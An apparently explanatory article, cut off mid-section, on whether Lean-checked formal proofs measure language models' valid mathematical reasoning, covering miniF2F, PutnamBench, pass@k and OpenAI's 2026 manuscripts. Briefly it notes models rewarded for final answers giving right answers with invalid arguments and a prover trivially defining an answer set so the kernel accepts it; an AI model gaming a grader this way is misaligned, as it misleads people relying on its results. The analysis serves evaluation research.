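# Machine-checked formal proofs as a measure of valid mathematical reasoning

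## What a proof assistant checks and which scores are compared

Researchers usually test how well large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do mathematics by comparing the model's final answer with a reference answer. This is easy to automate, but a wrong argument can produce a right answer. A pupil who reduces 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. A teacher who sees only the first answer would mark it correct and miss the faulty method.

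Language models can write out their reasoning, but benchmarks tend to match final answers instead of checking it. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *PutnamBench* that this is because checking an argument in ordinary language is imprecise and best done by human experts. With a proof assistant, the model writes its proof as code and a program checks that every step follows, so no expert has to check the argument. Some researchers have therefore proposed the share of problems with an accepted formal proof as a score that credits only valid reasoning. How far that works depends on what exactly the program checks.

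### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code that a computer can check. The most popular are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2014. Most Lean proofs use mathlib, a community library of definitions and proved theorems.

The sum of two even integers is even. Here is that theorem in Lean, adapted from *tech getting started* (2024), a beginner's guide from ZIB, a research institute in Berlin.

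```
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  use r + s
  rw [hr, hs]
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two integers m and n, gives the names `hm` and `hn` to the assumptions that they are even, and puts the conclusion after the colon. The word `by` starts the proof, and the indented lines are *tactics*, commands that change the current goal until nothing remains to prove.

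In mathlib, an integer m is even if m = r + r for some integer r. The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions and name the halves r and s, so m = r + r and n = s + s. The line `use r + s` proposes r + s as half of the sum, which leaves the goal m + n = (r + s) + (r + s). The `rw` ("rewrite") line replaces m with r + r and n with s + s, and `ring`, a tactic for routine algebra, proves the remaining equation. A textbook would do this in one line: 2r + 2s = 2(r + s).

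The tactics build a *proof term*, an expression in Lean's core logic, and Lean finally checks this term rather than the tactics. In that logic, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a proof of ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1", just as a real number ρ has the type ℝ. The term for the theorem above is essentially a function that takes m, n and evidence that each is even, and returns a pair consisting of the number r + s and a proof that m + n equals twice that number. Lean's online textbook explains that proofs of existence claims in Lean generally have this form, pairing a witness with a proof that it has the required property.

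The proof term then goes to the *kernel*, a small program that checks whether the term has the type that the theorem claims. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic can't make Lean unsound, because the kernel rejects any faulty term the tactic builds. Nor does it affect the check if a language model guessed the proof, copied half of it, or filled the file with nonsensical comments. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same arrangement in Rocq.

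The kernel could itself have bugs. This is one reason to keep it small, and programmers have written independent kernels in other languages to check it against. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents one that can check all of mathlib. It also notes that nobody reported a soundness bug (one that would let through a proof of something false) in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its entire release history.

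If the proof had `use r` instead of `use r + s`, the remaining goal would be (r + r) + (s + s) = r + r, which is false unless s is zero, and Lean would report an error. Lean would also report an error if the mathematics were correct but the last line misspelled `ring` as `rign`.

In Lean, someone who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will process the file with a warning. This makes it easy to set problems, because the prover can be given a statement ending in `sorry` and asked to replace that word with a proof. However, `sorry` relies on an axiom that can prove anything, according to Lean's manual. A grader must therefore check that no accepted proof depends on this axiom, even through a lemma (an auxiliary theorem). The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a normal finished proof uses none beyond three standard ones.

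The chapter on validating proofs in Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox (an isolated environment), replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly that statement. This still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the tool and its sandbox work, and that the statement is written correctly.

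More software can't remove that last assumption, though a second kernel can guard against bugs in the first. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) raises the case of a proof assistant whose definition of integer multiplication doesn't represent integer multiplication. The kernel would still correctly check theorems that use the definition, but those theorems wouldn't be about integer multiplication.

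### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Two collections of formal statements come up often in this debate. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 problems at school, undergraduate and olympiad level, split into validation and test sets of 244 each. The name comes from the "formal to formal" format of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build a system that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with both problems and proofs written in code.

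| Source of the problems | Number in the test set |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 20 |
| AIME, a US invitational contest | 15 |
| AMC, the US multiple-choice contests | 45 |
| MATH (a set of school competition problems), algebra | 70 |
| MATH, number theory | 60 |
| Other school and undergraduate exercises | 34 |

The validation set has the same make-up as the test set. More than half of the test set comes from MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty, and fewer than one in ten of its problems are from the IMO. Geometry and combinatorics problems are scarce because proof assistants at the time had little support for those subjects.

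People wrote all of the statements by hand, originally in Lean 3 and in Metamath, an older and more minimal system. Wenda Li and Xavier Martinet contributed partial versions in Isabelle and in HOL Light, another proof assistant. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) dates the Isabelle versions to March 2022. Volunteers later ported the Lean statements to Lean 4. Zheng and colleagues estimate that writing each statement takes a trained person about 15 minutes and reviewing it takes half as long. They excluded word problems in which most of the difficulty was writing the formal statement.

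PutnamBench is harder. Its problems come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, the main mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and require calculus, linear algebra and some abstract algebra as well as school mathematics. At its release in 2024 it had 640 problems, all stated in both Lean 4 and Isabelle and 412 also in Coq, for a total of 1,692 formal statements. The Lean collection has since grown to 672 problems. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin wrote the original statements over several months. Tsoukalas and colleagues report spending about 25 minutes per statement, and a second person checked each one.

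The benchmark doesn't include formal proofs. Its makers searched the public repositories of formal mathematics and found no Putnam theorems that matched theirs. A model can't have memorized a Lean proof that nobody had written, although it may well have been trained on the published solutions in prose.

### Three scores

Suppose a model attempts a set of problems. Researchers can mark its work in three ways.

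| Score | What the model writes | Who or what marks it | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy (A) | an answer | a comparison with the reference answer | a match, whatever the reasoning |
| Valid-proof rate (V) | an informal proof, in ordinary mathematical prose | human experts or other language models | a proof that the graders accept, including its answer where there is one |
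| Formal pass rate (F) | a proof in code | the proof assistant | an accepted proof of the given formal statement |

Each score is the share of problems that earn credit. If every problem has an answer and the graders mark the same written solutions that the answer check uses, V can't be higher than A, because a proof that ends in the wrong answer earns nothing. A − V is then the share of problems with a right answer but an argument that the graders rejected. Many olympiad problems only ask for a proof, so they have no answer to match and A doesn't apply to them.

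F has no fixed place in this order because the model produces a different piece of work for it, often from a different statement of the problem.

Papers on formal proving usually let the model try several times and report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. The obvious way to measure this is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with a success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who used the measure for computer programs, give a better estimator. Make n attempts at a problem, with n at least k, and count the c successes. The estimate for that problem is

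pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and one succeeds, so n = 4 and c = 1, and let k = 2. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts don't contain the success, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate is biased, and for k above 1 the result is too low on average. Here that rate is 1/4, which would give 1 − (3/4)², or about 0.44. If the benchmark had two more problems, one that the model solved in all four attempts and one that it never solved, the model's average pass@2 would be (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5 and its average pass@1 would be (0.25 + 1 + 0)/3,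 or about 0.42.

The choice of k can change a score greatly. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a pass@100 of about 63% on that theorem. A table that lists F at k = 100 beside A at k = 1 therefore compares scores based on very different numbers of attempts.

Two scores with the same number of attempts, k, can still involve different amounts of computation, because "attempt" has no standard size. In the PutnamBench experiments, one attempt by GPT-4 was a single written proof. COPRA uses GPT-4 to search for a proof step by step, and one of its attempts could include 60 queries to the model.

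Pass@k is still worth reporting for formal proofs because the kernel can pick out the attempts that pass. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes the best of k samples as picked by an oracle that already knows which ones pass. For final answers, nobody has that oracle outside a test, since a person who knew the right answer wouldn't need the model. For formal proofs, anyone can run a hundred attempts and keep one that the kernel accepts.

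### What acceptance and failure establish

An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, subject to the assumptions that Lean's manual lists. A failed attempt proves nothing about the mathematics, because the model may have had no idea how to prove the theorem or may have had a good idea and made a mistake in the code. Tsoukalas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for proofs in Lean 4 and found that it typically kept writing Lean 3. Lean 4 can't process Lean 3 code, so such an attempt fails even if the argument behind it is good.

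Sometimes a search for a proof fails because no proof exists. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) identified 16 statements in the original miniF2F that are unprovable as written, because of slips such as a missing bracket. Only an accepted proof that a statement is false would show that it is unprovable, however many attempts to prove it have failed.

Answer matching (A) is informative when the model fails, whereas F is informative when it succeeds. Valid reasoning from a correct reading of the problem can't end in a false answer, so if the reference answer is right, a wrong answer shows an error in the reasoning or in the reading of the problem. A matching answer can still come from an invalid argument.

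This makes the gap between them hard to interpret. A model might have an A of 80% and an F of 30% on what look like the same problems. Some of the missing 50 points could be correct answers reached by bad arguments, and some could be sound arguments that the model never turned into working Lean. We can't tell these apart from the two scores alone. A fair comparison also needs formal and informal versions of the problems that match.

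The formal version of a problem often differs from the original because its statement contains the answer. A proof assistant checks theorems, and "find the value of x" isn't a theorem, so Zheng and colleagues wrote the answers into the statements in miniF2F. For multiple-choice problems, they included only the correct option. For a problem that asks for all numbers with some property, the prover has to show that a given list is correct. They concede that this is "at times, a much easier exercise".

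The Lean version can also be a harder problem, as one of their own examples shows. A problem from the AMC 12 contest of 2000 gives two non-zero real numbers with ab = a − b and asks which of five options is a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab. A contestant can try a = 1 and b = 1/2, get 2, and find it among the options. That is a valid solution, since the question only asks for a possible value. The Lean version states the answer but requires a proof that the expression equals 2 for *every* such pair. The algebra is short, though the contestant doesn't need it. Since a − b = ab, a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (ab)² + 2ab. Dividing by ab gives a/b + b/a = ab + 2, so the whole expression equals 2.

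Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, and for these PutnamBench defines the answer in the Lean file outside the theorem statement. A prover can then be given the official answer, as is usual on other benchmarks, or be required to supply its own before proving it correct.

In the harder version, someone still has to look at the prover's answer. Problem B5 of 2008 asks for all functions of a certain kind, and the official solution is two families, x + n and −x + n for whole numbers n. But a prover could define the solution as "the set of all functions with the required property" and then trivially prove that this set is correct, and the kernel would accept the proof.

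## The view that only a machine-checked proof shows valid reasoning

The case for scoring models by accepted proofs comes mostly from people who build formal provers. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a general-purpose model reasons in prose and a specialized model writes Lean. The paper's introduction argues that language models often produce confident but wrong solutions, and that their reasoning often contains serious flaws even when the answer is right. It adds that checking proofs by hand is "time-consuming, difficult, and error-prone" and that models acting as graders make mistakes too, while Lean can check a proof "automatically and unambiguously".

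Axiom, a startup whose prover solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, says in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that it wants a world where "human intuitions are grounded by machine verification". Other companies are interested too, including the startup Harmonic, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In that article, Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, says of this interest that people are recognizing that general intelligence needs the insights of machine learning combined with "the precision you get from mathematics".

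### The argument

A correct final answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning. A model that picks at random on a five-option AMC problem will be right a fifth of the time. Random guessing rarely works on the AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but a model can get the right answer by working out a few small cases and extending the pattern, or by making two sign errors that cancel.

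Asking for a written proof helps, but prose proofs omit steps because including every one would make them unreadable. Writers expect readers to fill in the routine steps, but a gap looks the same on the page whether the missing step is routine or false.

AxiomProver's solution to Problem A2 of the 2025 Putnam, for example, uses the fact that h(x) = cos x − (1 − 4x²/π²) is never positive between 0 and π/2. This looks obvious from the graph Axiom prints, and a contestant might just write "clearly h ≤ 0". The claim still needs a proof, because the graph touches zero at both ends and a small crossing there would be invisible. The curve starts at zero, flat, and bends downwards, so it drops below zero. Later it bends upwards, and it reaches zero again at π/2. A curve that bends upwards lies below the straight line between its ends, and here that line climbs from a negative value to zero, so the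 curve can't cross zero before π/2. A human grader may or may not require this argument, but Lean always requires a proof of the claim.

Someone has to catch the false steps in a proof. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Experts are scarce and get tired. Models can grade proofs far more cheaply, but they can accept text that only reads like a proof.

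A kernel applies the same rules to every line of a proof and ignores the wording around the code. AxiomProver's solution to one Putnam problem is 2,054 lines long. Few people could read all of it with equal care, but the kernel only needs more time to check a longer proof.

So invalid arguments can count toward final-answer accuracy (A) and the valid-proof rate (V), but practically none count toward the formal pass rate (F). This difference matters more as developers train models to raise these scores. Learning to write more convincingly can raise a model's V but not its F.

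### Right answers with wrong arguments

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer matters because right answers do not reliably come with right reasoning. Varambally and colleagues list the faults that earlier studies found: "proving" by example, logical fallacies, unjustified assumptions and calculation errors. Skipping cases is another fault.

Such faults can leave the answer intact, even in easy problems. To find the largest solution of x² = 3x, someone might divide both sides by x and get x = 3. This is correct, but the division skips the case x = 0, so the same method would give the wrong number of solutions. Similarly, someone looking for the smallest sum of squares of two non-negative numbers that add up to 2 might assume without justification that the numbers must be equal. This gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is right, but the same assumption also gives 2 for the largest sum of squares,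 which is actually 4.

Proof by example is harder to spot on a difficult problem. Problem A4 of the 2025 Putnam asks for the smallest k for which 2,025 real k-by-k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes only with itself and its two neighbors. (Matrices A and B commute if AB = BA.) Axiom describes how two of its mathematicians approached the problem. One ruled out k = 2 and felt that the answer was probably 3. Together they found constructions for circles of up to ten matrices, but nothing close to a general one.

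The answer is indeed 3. They knew they didn't have a proof, but on a test that checks only the final answer, they could have written "3" and received full credit.

Ruling out k = 2 is the easy half. If a 2-by-2 matrix isn't a multiple of the identity, any two matrices that commute with it also commute with each other. A₁ and A₃ both commute with A₂, so they would commute with each other, which the problem forbids. (A₂ can't be a multiple of the identity, because it would then commute with everything.)

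The other half requires constructing a circle of 2,025 matrices. AxiomProver chose a unit vector in three-dimensional space for each matrix and let the matrix be the projection onto that vector. Two such projections commute only if their vectors are perpendicular or lie on the same line, so it's enough to find a ring of 2,025 vectors on different lines, each perpendicular to its two neighbors and to no others.

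Such rings don't exist for every length. In a ring of four, the first and third vectors would both have to be perpendicular to the second and fourth. That forces the first and third onto the same line, so their projections commute when they shouldn't. The proof therefore has to establish that the construction works for 2,025, which a few successful small cases can't do. According to Axiom, most lines of the Lean proof went into this check, which a human mathematician would dismiss as intuitive.

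*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such faults are in models' work. The researchers gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release, so the models couldn't have seen solutions. Experts marked the written proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model earned less than 5%, although models of that generation did very well on the AIME. Models that graded the same proofs gave far higher marks than the experts did.

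This is good evidence that the models couldn't prove hard theorems in early 2025, but weaker evidence that their right answers came from bad arguments. Most USAMO problems have no final answer to check, and they're much harder than AIME problems, so the contrast between the two contests reflects difficulty as well as marking.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* by checking both the answer and the reasoning on the same problems. They turned olympiad inequalities into questions with short answers, such as the best possible constant in an inequality. One language model checked the answer, and four others each looked for one kind of flaw in the solution: arguing from special cases, logical gaps, careless approximation or miscalculation. Across 29 models, the additional checks lowered scores by up to 65.5 percentage points, and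 even OpenAI's o1 scored below 10% under them.

The gap between A and V is very large, probably larger than for most kinds of problem, because the best constant in an inequality is often easy to guess by setting all the variables equal, as in the example above. A solution also failed if any one of the four graders objected, and the graders were fallible models.

Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in olympiad solutions that they annotated in detail. They suggested that it arises because developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, whether or not the reasoning is valid. They also found that models used as graders often missed the flaws.

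All three studies tested models that are now old. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached gold-medal level at the IMO, where full marks require full arguments. The best models no longer score below 5% on a national olympiad. The more pressing question in 2026 is whether anyone can tell good proofs from bad ones on research problems, where no official solution exists and few people can follow the argument.

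### A missing step in an olympiad proof

Careful readers can miss a gap even in a short proof. In 2023 a group at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 could write a correct informal proof for Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO. Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov later wrote a formal proof for the same problem. They report in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) that writing it made it obvious that GPT-4's proof lacked a crucial step.

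The problem asks for all functions f from the positive real numbers to the positive real numbers such that, for each x, exactly one y satisfies

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2.

The function f(x) = 1/x is a natural guess. It turns the left side into x/y + y/x, which is at least 2 and equals 2 only when y = x. So exactly one y works, and the guess is a solution. The hard part is to show that there are no other solutions.

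Call the unique y the partner of x. The inequality stays the same if we swap x and y, so x is also the partner of y. Suppose that y is different from x. Then x isn't its own partner, so putting x in both places breaks the inequality. This gives 2x·f(x) > 2, so f(x) > 1/x. Similarly, f(y) > 1/y. But then x·f(y) + y·f(x) is greater than x/y + y/x, which is at least 2, and this contradicts x and y being partners. So every x is its own partner, which gives f(x) ≤ 1/x.

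It's tempting to stop here, because 1/x has appeared, but we only have an inequality. Suppose f(x) were smaller than 1/x for some x. Let y be the square root of x/f(x), which is then different from x. We know that f(y) ≤ 1/y, so

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ x/y + y·f(x) = 2√(x·f(x)) < 2.

This y would be another partner for x, which the problem rules out. So f(x) = 1/x.

A solution that left out the last paragraph or the argument about partners would still give the right function. In Lean, the writer has to state and prove each of these facts, so an omission leaves an unproved goal. The formal proof by Yousefzadeh and colleagues is about 260 lines long.

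This single case doesn't tell us how often expert readers miss such gaps. People, not the kernel, found the gap while writing their own formal proof, by comparing what Lean required with what GPT-4 had written. Formalization can expose a gap in a prose proof, but someone has to do the formalizing. A formal proof also doesn't show that an earlier prose proof of the same theorem was valid, since in this case the theorem was true and the formal proof was accepted, but the prose proof had a gap.

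### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's 2026 releases reflect the same view. On 1 August the company published ten results by an internal model. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it helped formalize the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

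The next release was much larger, but not all of its proofs were formalized. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results, with Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and a promise to add more. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formalization could contain errors.

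Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses.

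A kernel is good at catching this kind of sign error, because the step that depends on the error doesn't follow. A complete formalization would also have protected the two dependent papers, because Lean would have shown that they relied on something unproved. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, given how skeptical mathematicians are of AI.

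Reading the rest will take a long time. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, and that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer found a paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile papers as "a serious hallucination". That reply doesn't show the paper is wrong. An accepted formal proof would help most in cases like these, where the paper is unreadable, the grader is unreliable, and nobody knows yet whether the paper is correct.

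A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, had asked for such proofs. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI companies formalize the proofs they release "as far as possible" and include a file for comparator, the tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. If this would take too long, companies should state how much of the proof they have formalized. For example, a proof might be complete except for some standard results that mathematicians already accept, in which case the kernel has checked that the new theorem follows if those results hold.

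AGMAI doesn't treat a formal proof as enough. It holds that human understanding remains paramount and asks companies to fund work to achieve it. If Lean accepts a 2,000-line proof, a mathematician can be certain that the theorem is true and still not know why.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formalization after the withdrawals. If each family has one main result, that's about 156 of 372. This percentage doesn't measure how often the model reasoned validly, because the other 58% are unchecked rather than refuted. OpenAI plans to formalize more of them, which will raise the percentage months after the model did its reasoning. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate of 3 in 722 either, since they only count errors that OpenAI acknowledged within a day.

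The published manuscripts also came from a larger set of attempts. AGMAI asks companies to say how many problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI published statistics on the number of problems attempted, but International Business Times Australia describes the manuscripts as those the company judged significant enough to publish, so 372 out of 4,000 isn't a success rate. Some of the remaining problems may have had valid solutions that OpenAI found uninteresting.

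### Why the pass rate isn't a rate of valid reasoning

The argument for formal proof is strong when applied to accepted proofs, but it doesn't cover failed attempts, which also affect a pass rate.

Suppose that invalid arguments never get through and that a valid argument ends up as an accepted Lean proof with probability t. Then, roughly,

F = V × t.

A model could reach an F of 24% by finding valid arguments for 24% of the problems and formalizing all of them, or by finding valid arguments for 75% and formalizing about a third of those.

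The 75% figure is close to a real result. Yousefzadeh and colleagues broke formal proofs of thirteen IMO problems into 1,329 lemmas and gave each formal statement to OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025. They asked it to explain its approach and write a Lean proof, and reviewed the results by hand. Whenever the proof failed, they sent the model Lean's error messages, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the totals and three of the problems.

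| Lemmas from | Number of lemmas | Correct in prose | Accepted in Lean after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 1965, Problem 2 | 73 | 97.3% | 16.4% |
| IMO 1983, Problem 6 | 53 | 64.2% | 34.0% |
| IMO 2022, Problem 2 | 61 | 77.0% | 41.0% |
| All thirteen problems | 1,329 | 75.5% | 23.8% |

Lean accepted o3-mini's proofs of only about a quarter of the lemmas, although the model had a valid prose argument for about three quarters. Judging by Lean alone would therefore understate how often its reasoning was valid. A different argument in Lean can't explain much of this gap, because the prose and the code followed the same approach for 96.4% of the lemmas. Lean accepted only 6.0% of the first attempts.

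o3-mini did much better in prose on the 1965 lemmas than on the 1983 ones, but much worse in Lean. F would rank problems correctly if t were the same everywhere, since it would then be a scaled-down V, but this reversal suggests that t varies. So we can't rely on a low F even to identify which topics a model reasons about badly.

This gap will shrink as models get better at writing Lean, and o3-mini is far behind current provers. But the work of formalizing still varies a lot from one argument to another. For Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam, Axiom's team and AxiomProver had the same idea, which takes a couple of paragraphs to sketch in English. AxiomProver took 518 minutes to generate the 2,054-line Lean proof. Axiom calls this "the tax you pay" for a machine-checked proof. A prover with a smaller budget might have had the same idea and scored zero.

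Varambally and colleagues, who argue firmly for Lean, similarly cite human grading in which general-purpose models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in prose, when the best public provers solved 13% formally. They conclude that provers need help from informal reasoning, which HILBERT is meant to supply, and they don't treat the 70-point gap as evidence that the prose solutions were flawed.

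The number of attempts matters as well. In their comparison on miniF2F, the prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solves 74.6% of problems with four attempts per problem and 92.2% with 8,192. On some problems it may have failed thousands of times for every accepted proof. Those failures hardly matter if we only want a proof of the theorem, but they matter a lot if we want to know whether to trust the model's next argument when no kernel checks it.

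A system can also reason badly on the way to a valid proof. HILBERT splits a theorem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one. Some claims turn out to be false or to lack a necessary condition, and the system then rewrites its plan. The finished proof contains neither the faulty claims nor the revisions. Working by trial and revision is a good way to do mathematics, and people do it too, but F only records that the process produced a valid proof.

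The model also doesn't supply every step in an accepted proof. A tactic such as `ring` does routine algebra by itself, and other tactics search for whole arguments. A model could therefore prove a theorem in Lean that it couldn't prove correctly in prose, so F can be higher than V as well as lower. The simple formula above doesn't account for this.

F can still reasonably be treated as a minimum. If a system has an F of 60% on formal statements that match the original problems, it can produce valid proofs for at least 60% of those problems with the computation it was allowed, and no grader has to trust the system's claims. Neither A nor V provides that guarantee. But the minimum applies only to what the system can eventually prove, and a model that needs eight thousand attempts to find a valid proof may reason invalidly most of the time.

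## The view that failing in Lean says little about the mathematics

A model's formal pass rate (F) falls below its rate of valid reasoning by an amount that depends on t, the chance that a valid argument ends up as an accepted Lean proof. Several groups that test general-purpose models in Lean think t is very small. They attribute most failures to trouble with Lean's syntax, its types and the contents of mathlib, so they think a model with an F of 5% may still reason soundly about most of the problems.

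Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, conclude from tests on olympiad problems that "mathematical reasoning is not the bottleneck". Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, reach much the same conclusion about several models on problems in analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits and continuity. Both groups' claims are about failed attempts, and neither group doubts that accepted proofs are valid.

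### What a Lean proof needs beyond a valid argument

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) prints an exercise from a probability course, with several models' answers, that shows how much a few lines of prose can grow when written in Lean. A function μ gives each set a non-negative size. The sizes of two disjoint sets add up, and if a sequence of sets shrinks to the empty set, their sizes tend to 0. The task is to prove that sizes also add up for an infinite sequence of disjoint sets A₀, A₁, A₂, ….

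The proof is short in prose. Let Bₙ be the union of all the sets from Aₙ onwards. The whole union then has size μ(A₀) + … + μ(Aₙ₋₁) + μ(Bₙ). The Bₙ shrink to the empty set, so the last term tends to 0 and the sum of the other terms tends to the size of the whole union.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a Lean proof along these lines that the kernel accepted, and it takes roughly a hundred lines. Part of that length comes from the clause "the Bₙ shrink to the empty set". One half of the clause is that each Bₙ contains the next. The other half is that no point lies in all of them, and in Lean it looks like this (adapted from Claude's proof):

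```
theorem tails_empty {Ω : Type*} (A : ℕ → Set Ω)
    (disj : ∀ i j, i ≠ j → Disjoint (A i) (A j)) :
    (⋂ n, ⋃ k ≥ n, A k) = ∅ := by
  rw [Set.eq_empty_iff_forall_notMem]
  intro x hx
  simp only [Set.mem_iInter, Set.mem_iUnion] at hx
  obtain ⟨i, _, hi⟩ := hx 0
  obtain ⟨j, hij, hj⟩ := hx (i + 1)
  have ne : i ≠ j := by omega
  exact Set.disjoint_left.mp (disj i j ne) hi hj
```

The `rw` line turns "this set is empty" into "no point belongs to it". The next two lines introduce an x assumed to belong to it and unfold the definitions of intersection and union. `hx` then becomes the statement that, for every n, x lies in some Aₖ with k ≥ n. Taking n = 0 gives a set Aᵢ that contains x, and taking n = i + 1 gives a later set Aⱼ that contains x. The tactic `omega`, which does whole-number arithmetic, proves that i and j are different, and the last line derives a contradiction, because disjoint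 sets can't share a point.

A reader supplies this argument in a second or two, and a model that leaves it out of a prose proof hasn't reasoned badly. In Lean the model has to write it out and use mathlib's name for the lemma in the `rw` line. For the same lemma in the same exercise, Claude used a name ending in `forall_not_mem` and Gemini 3 Pro used one ending in `forall_notMem`. Mathlib changed its spelling of such names in 2025 and kept the old ones working for a while. A model that learned the library from older code can easily write a name that no longer exists.

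Number types cause a different kind of trouble. On paper, 2 is the same number whether someone is counting or measuring, but in Lean the natural number 2 and the real number 2 have different types, and the writer has to convert between them. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 = 0 and the identity (n − 1) + 1 = n fails for n = 0. Non-negative real numbers have their own type, NNReal, where subtraction also stops at zero. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt at the exercise followed the same plan as Claude's, but Lean rejected it because the final step, about convergence, applied lemmas about ordinary real numbers to values of type NNReal.

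Measure theory, the general theory of sizes of sets, needs another type that includes infinity. Pu and colleagues report that confusing this type with the ordinary reals is the most common type error in their field. They also describe how analysts often treat two functions as the same if they differ only on a negligible set, and then talk about the function's value at a point. In Lean, one has to choose between the whole class of such functions and one particular function, and a proof that moves between them needs extra steps that a textbook would leave out.

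Lean also looks up many background facts automatically, for example that the real numbers form a field. This process, called *type-class resolution*, can fail on a sound argument. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted an exercise in algebraic geometry using a strategy that Ravi and colleagues judge to be right, but Lean couldn't find one of the facts it needed. Lean accepted GPT-5.2's proof because the proof constructed those facts explicitly.

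Finally, mathlib may lack the theory a proof needs. A prose proof can cite a standard theorem by name, but a Lean proof has to prove the theorem first if mathlib doesn't contain it. This is a well-known problem in olympiad geometry. Kung and colleagues tried seven systems on six easier and eight harder geometry problems, and no system proved more than one problem in either group. They attribute this to the difficulty of olympiad geometry in Lean without a special-purpose library.

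### Giving the model a correct proof

These examples show that a sound plan can fail in Lean, but not how often this happens. In June 2026, Kung and colleagues tried one way to find out, which was to supply the mathematics and see whether the model still failed.

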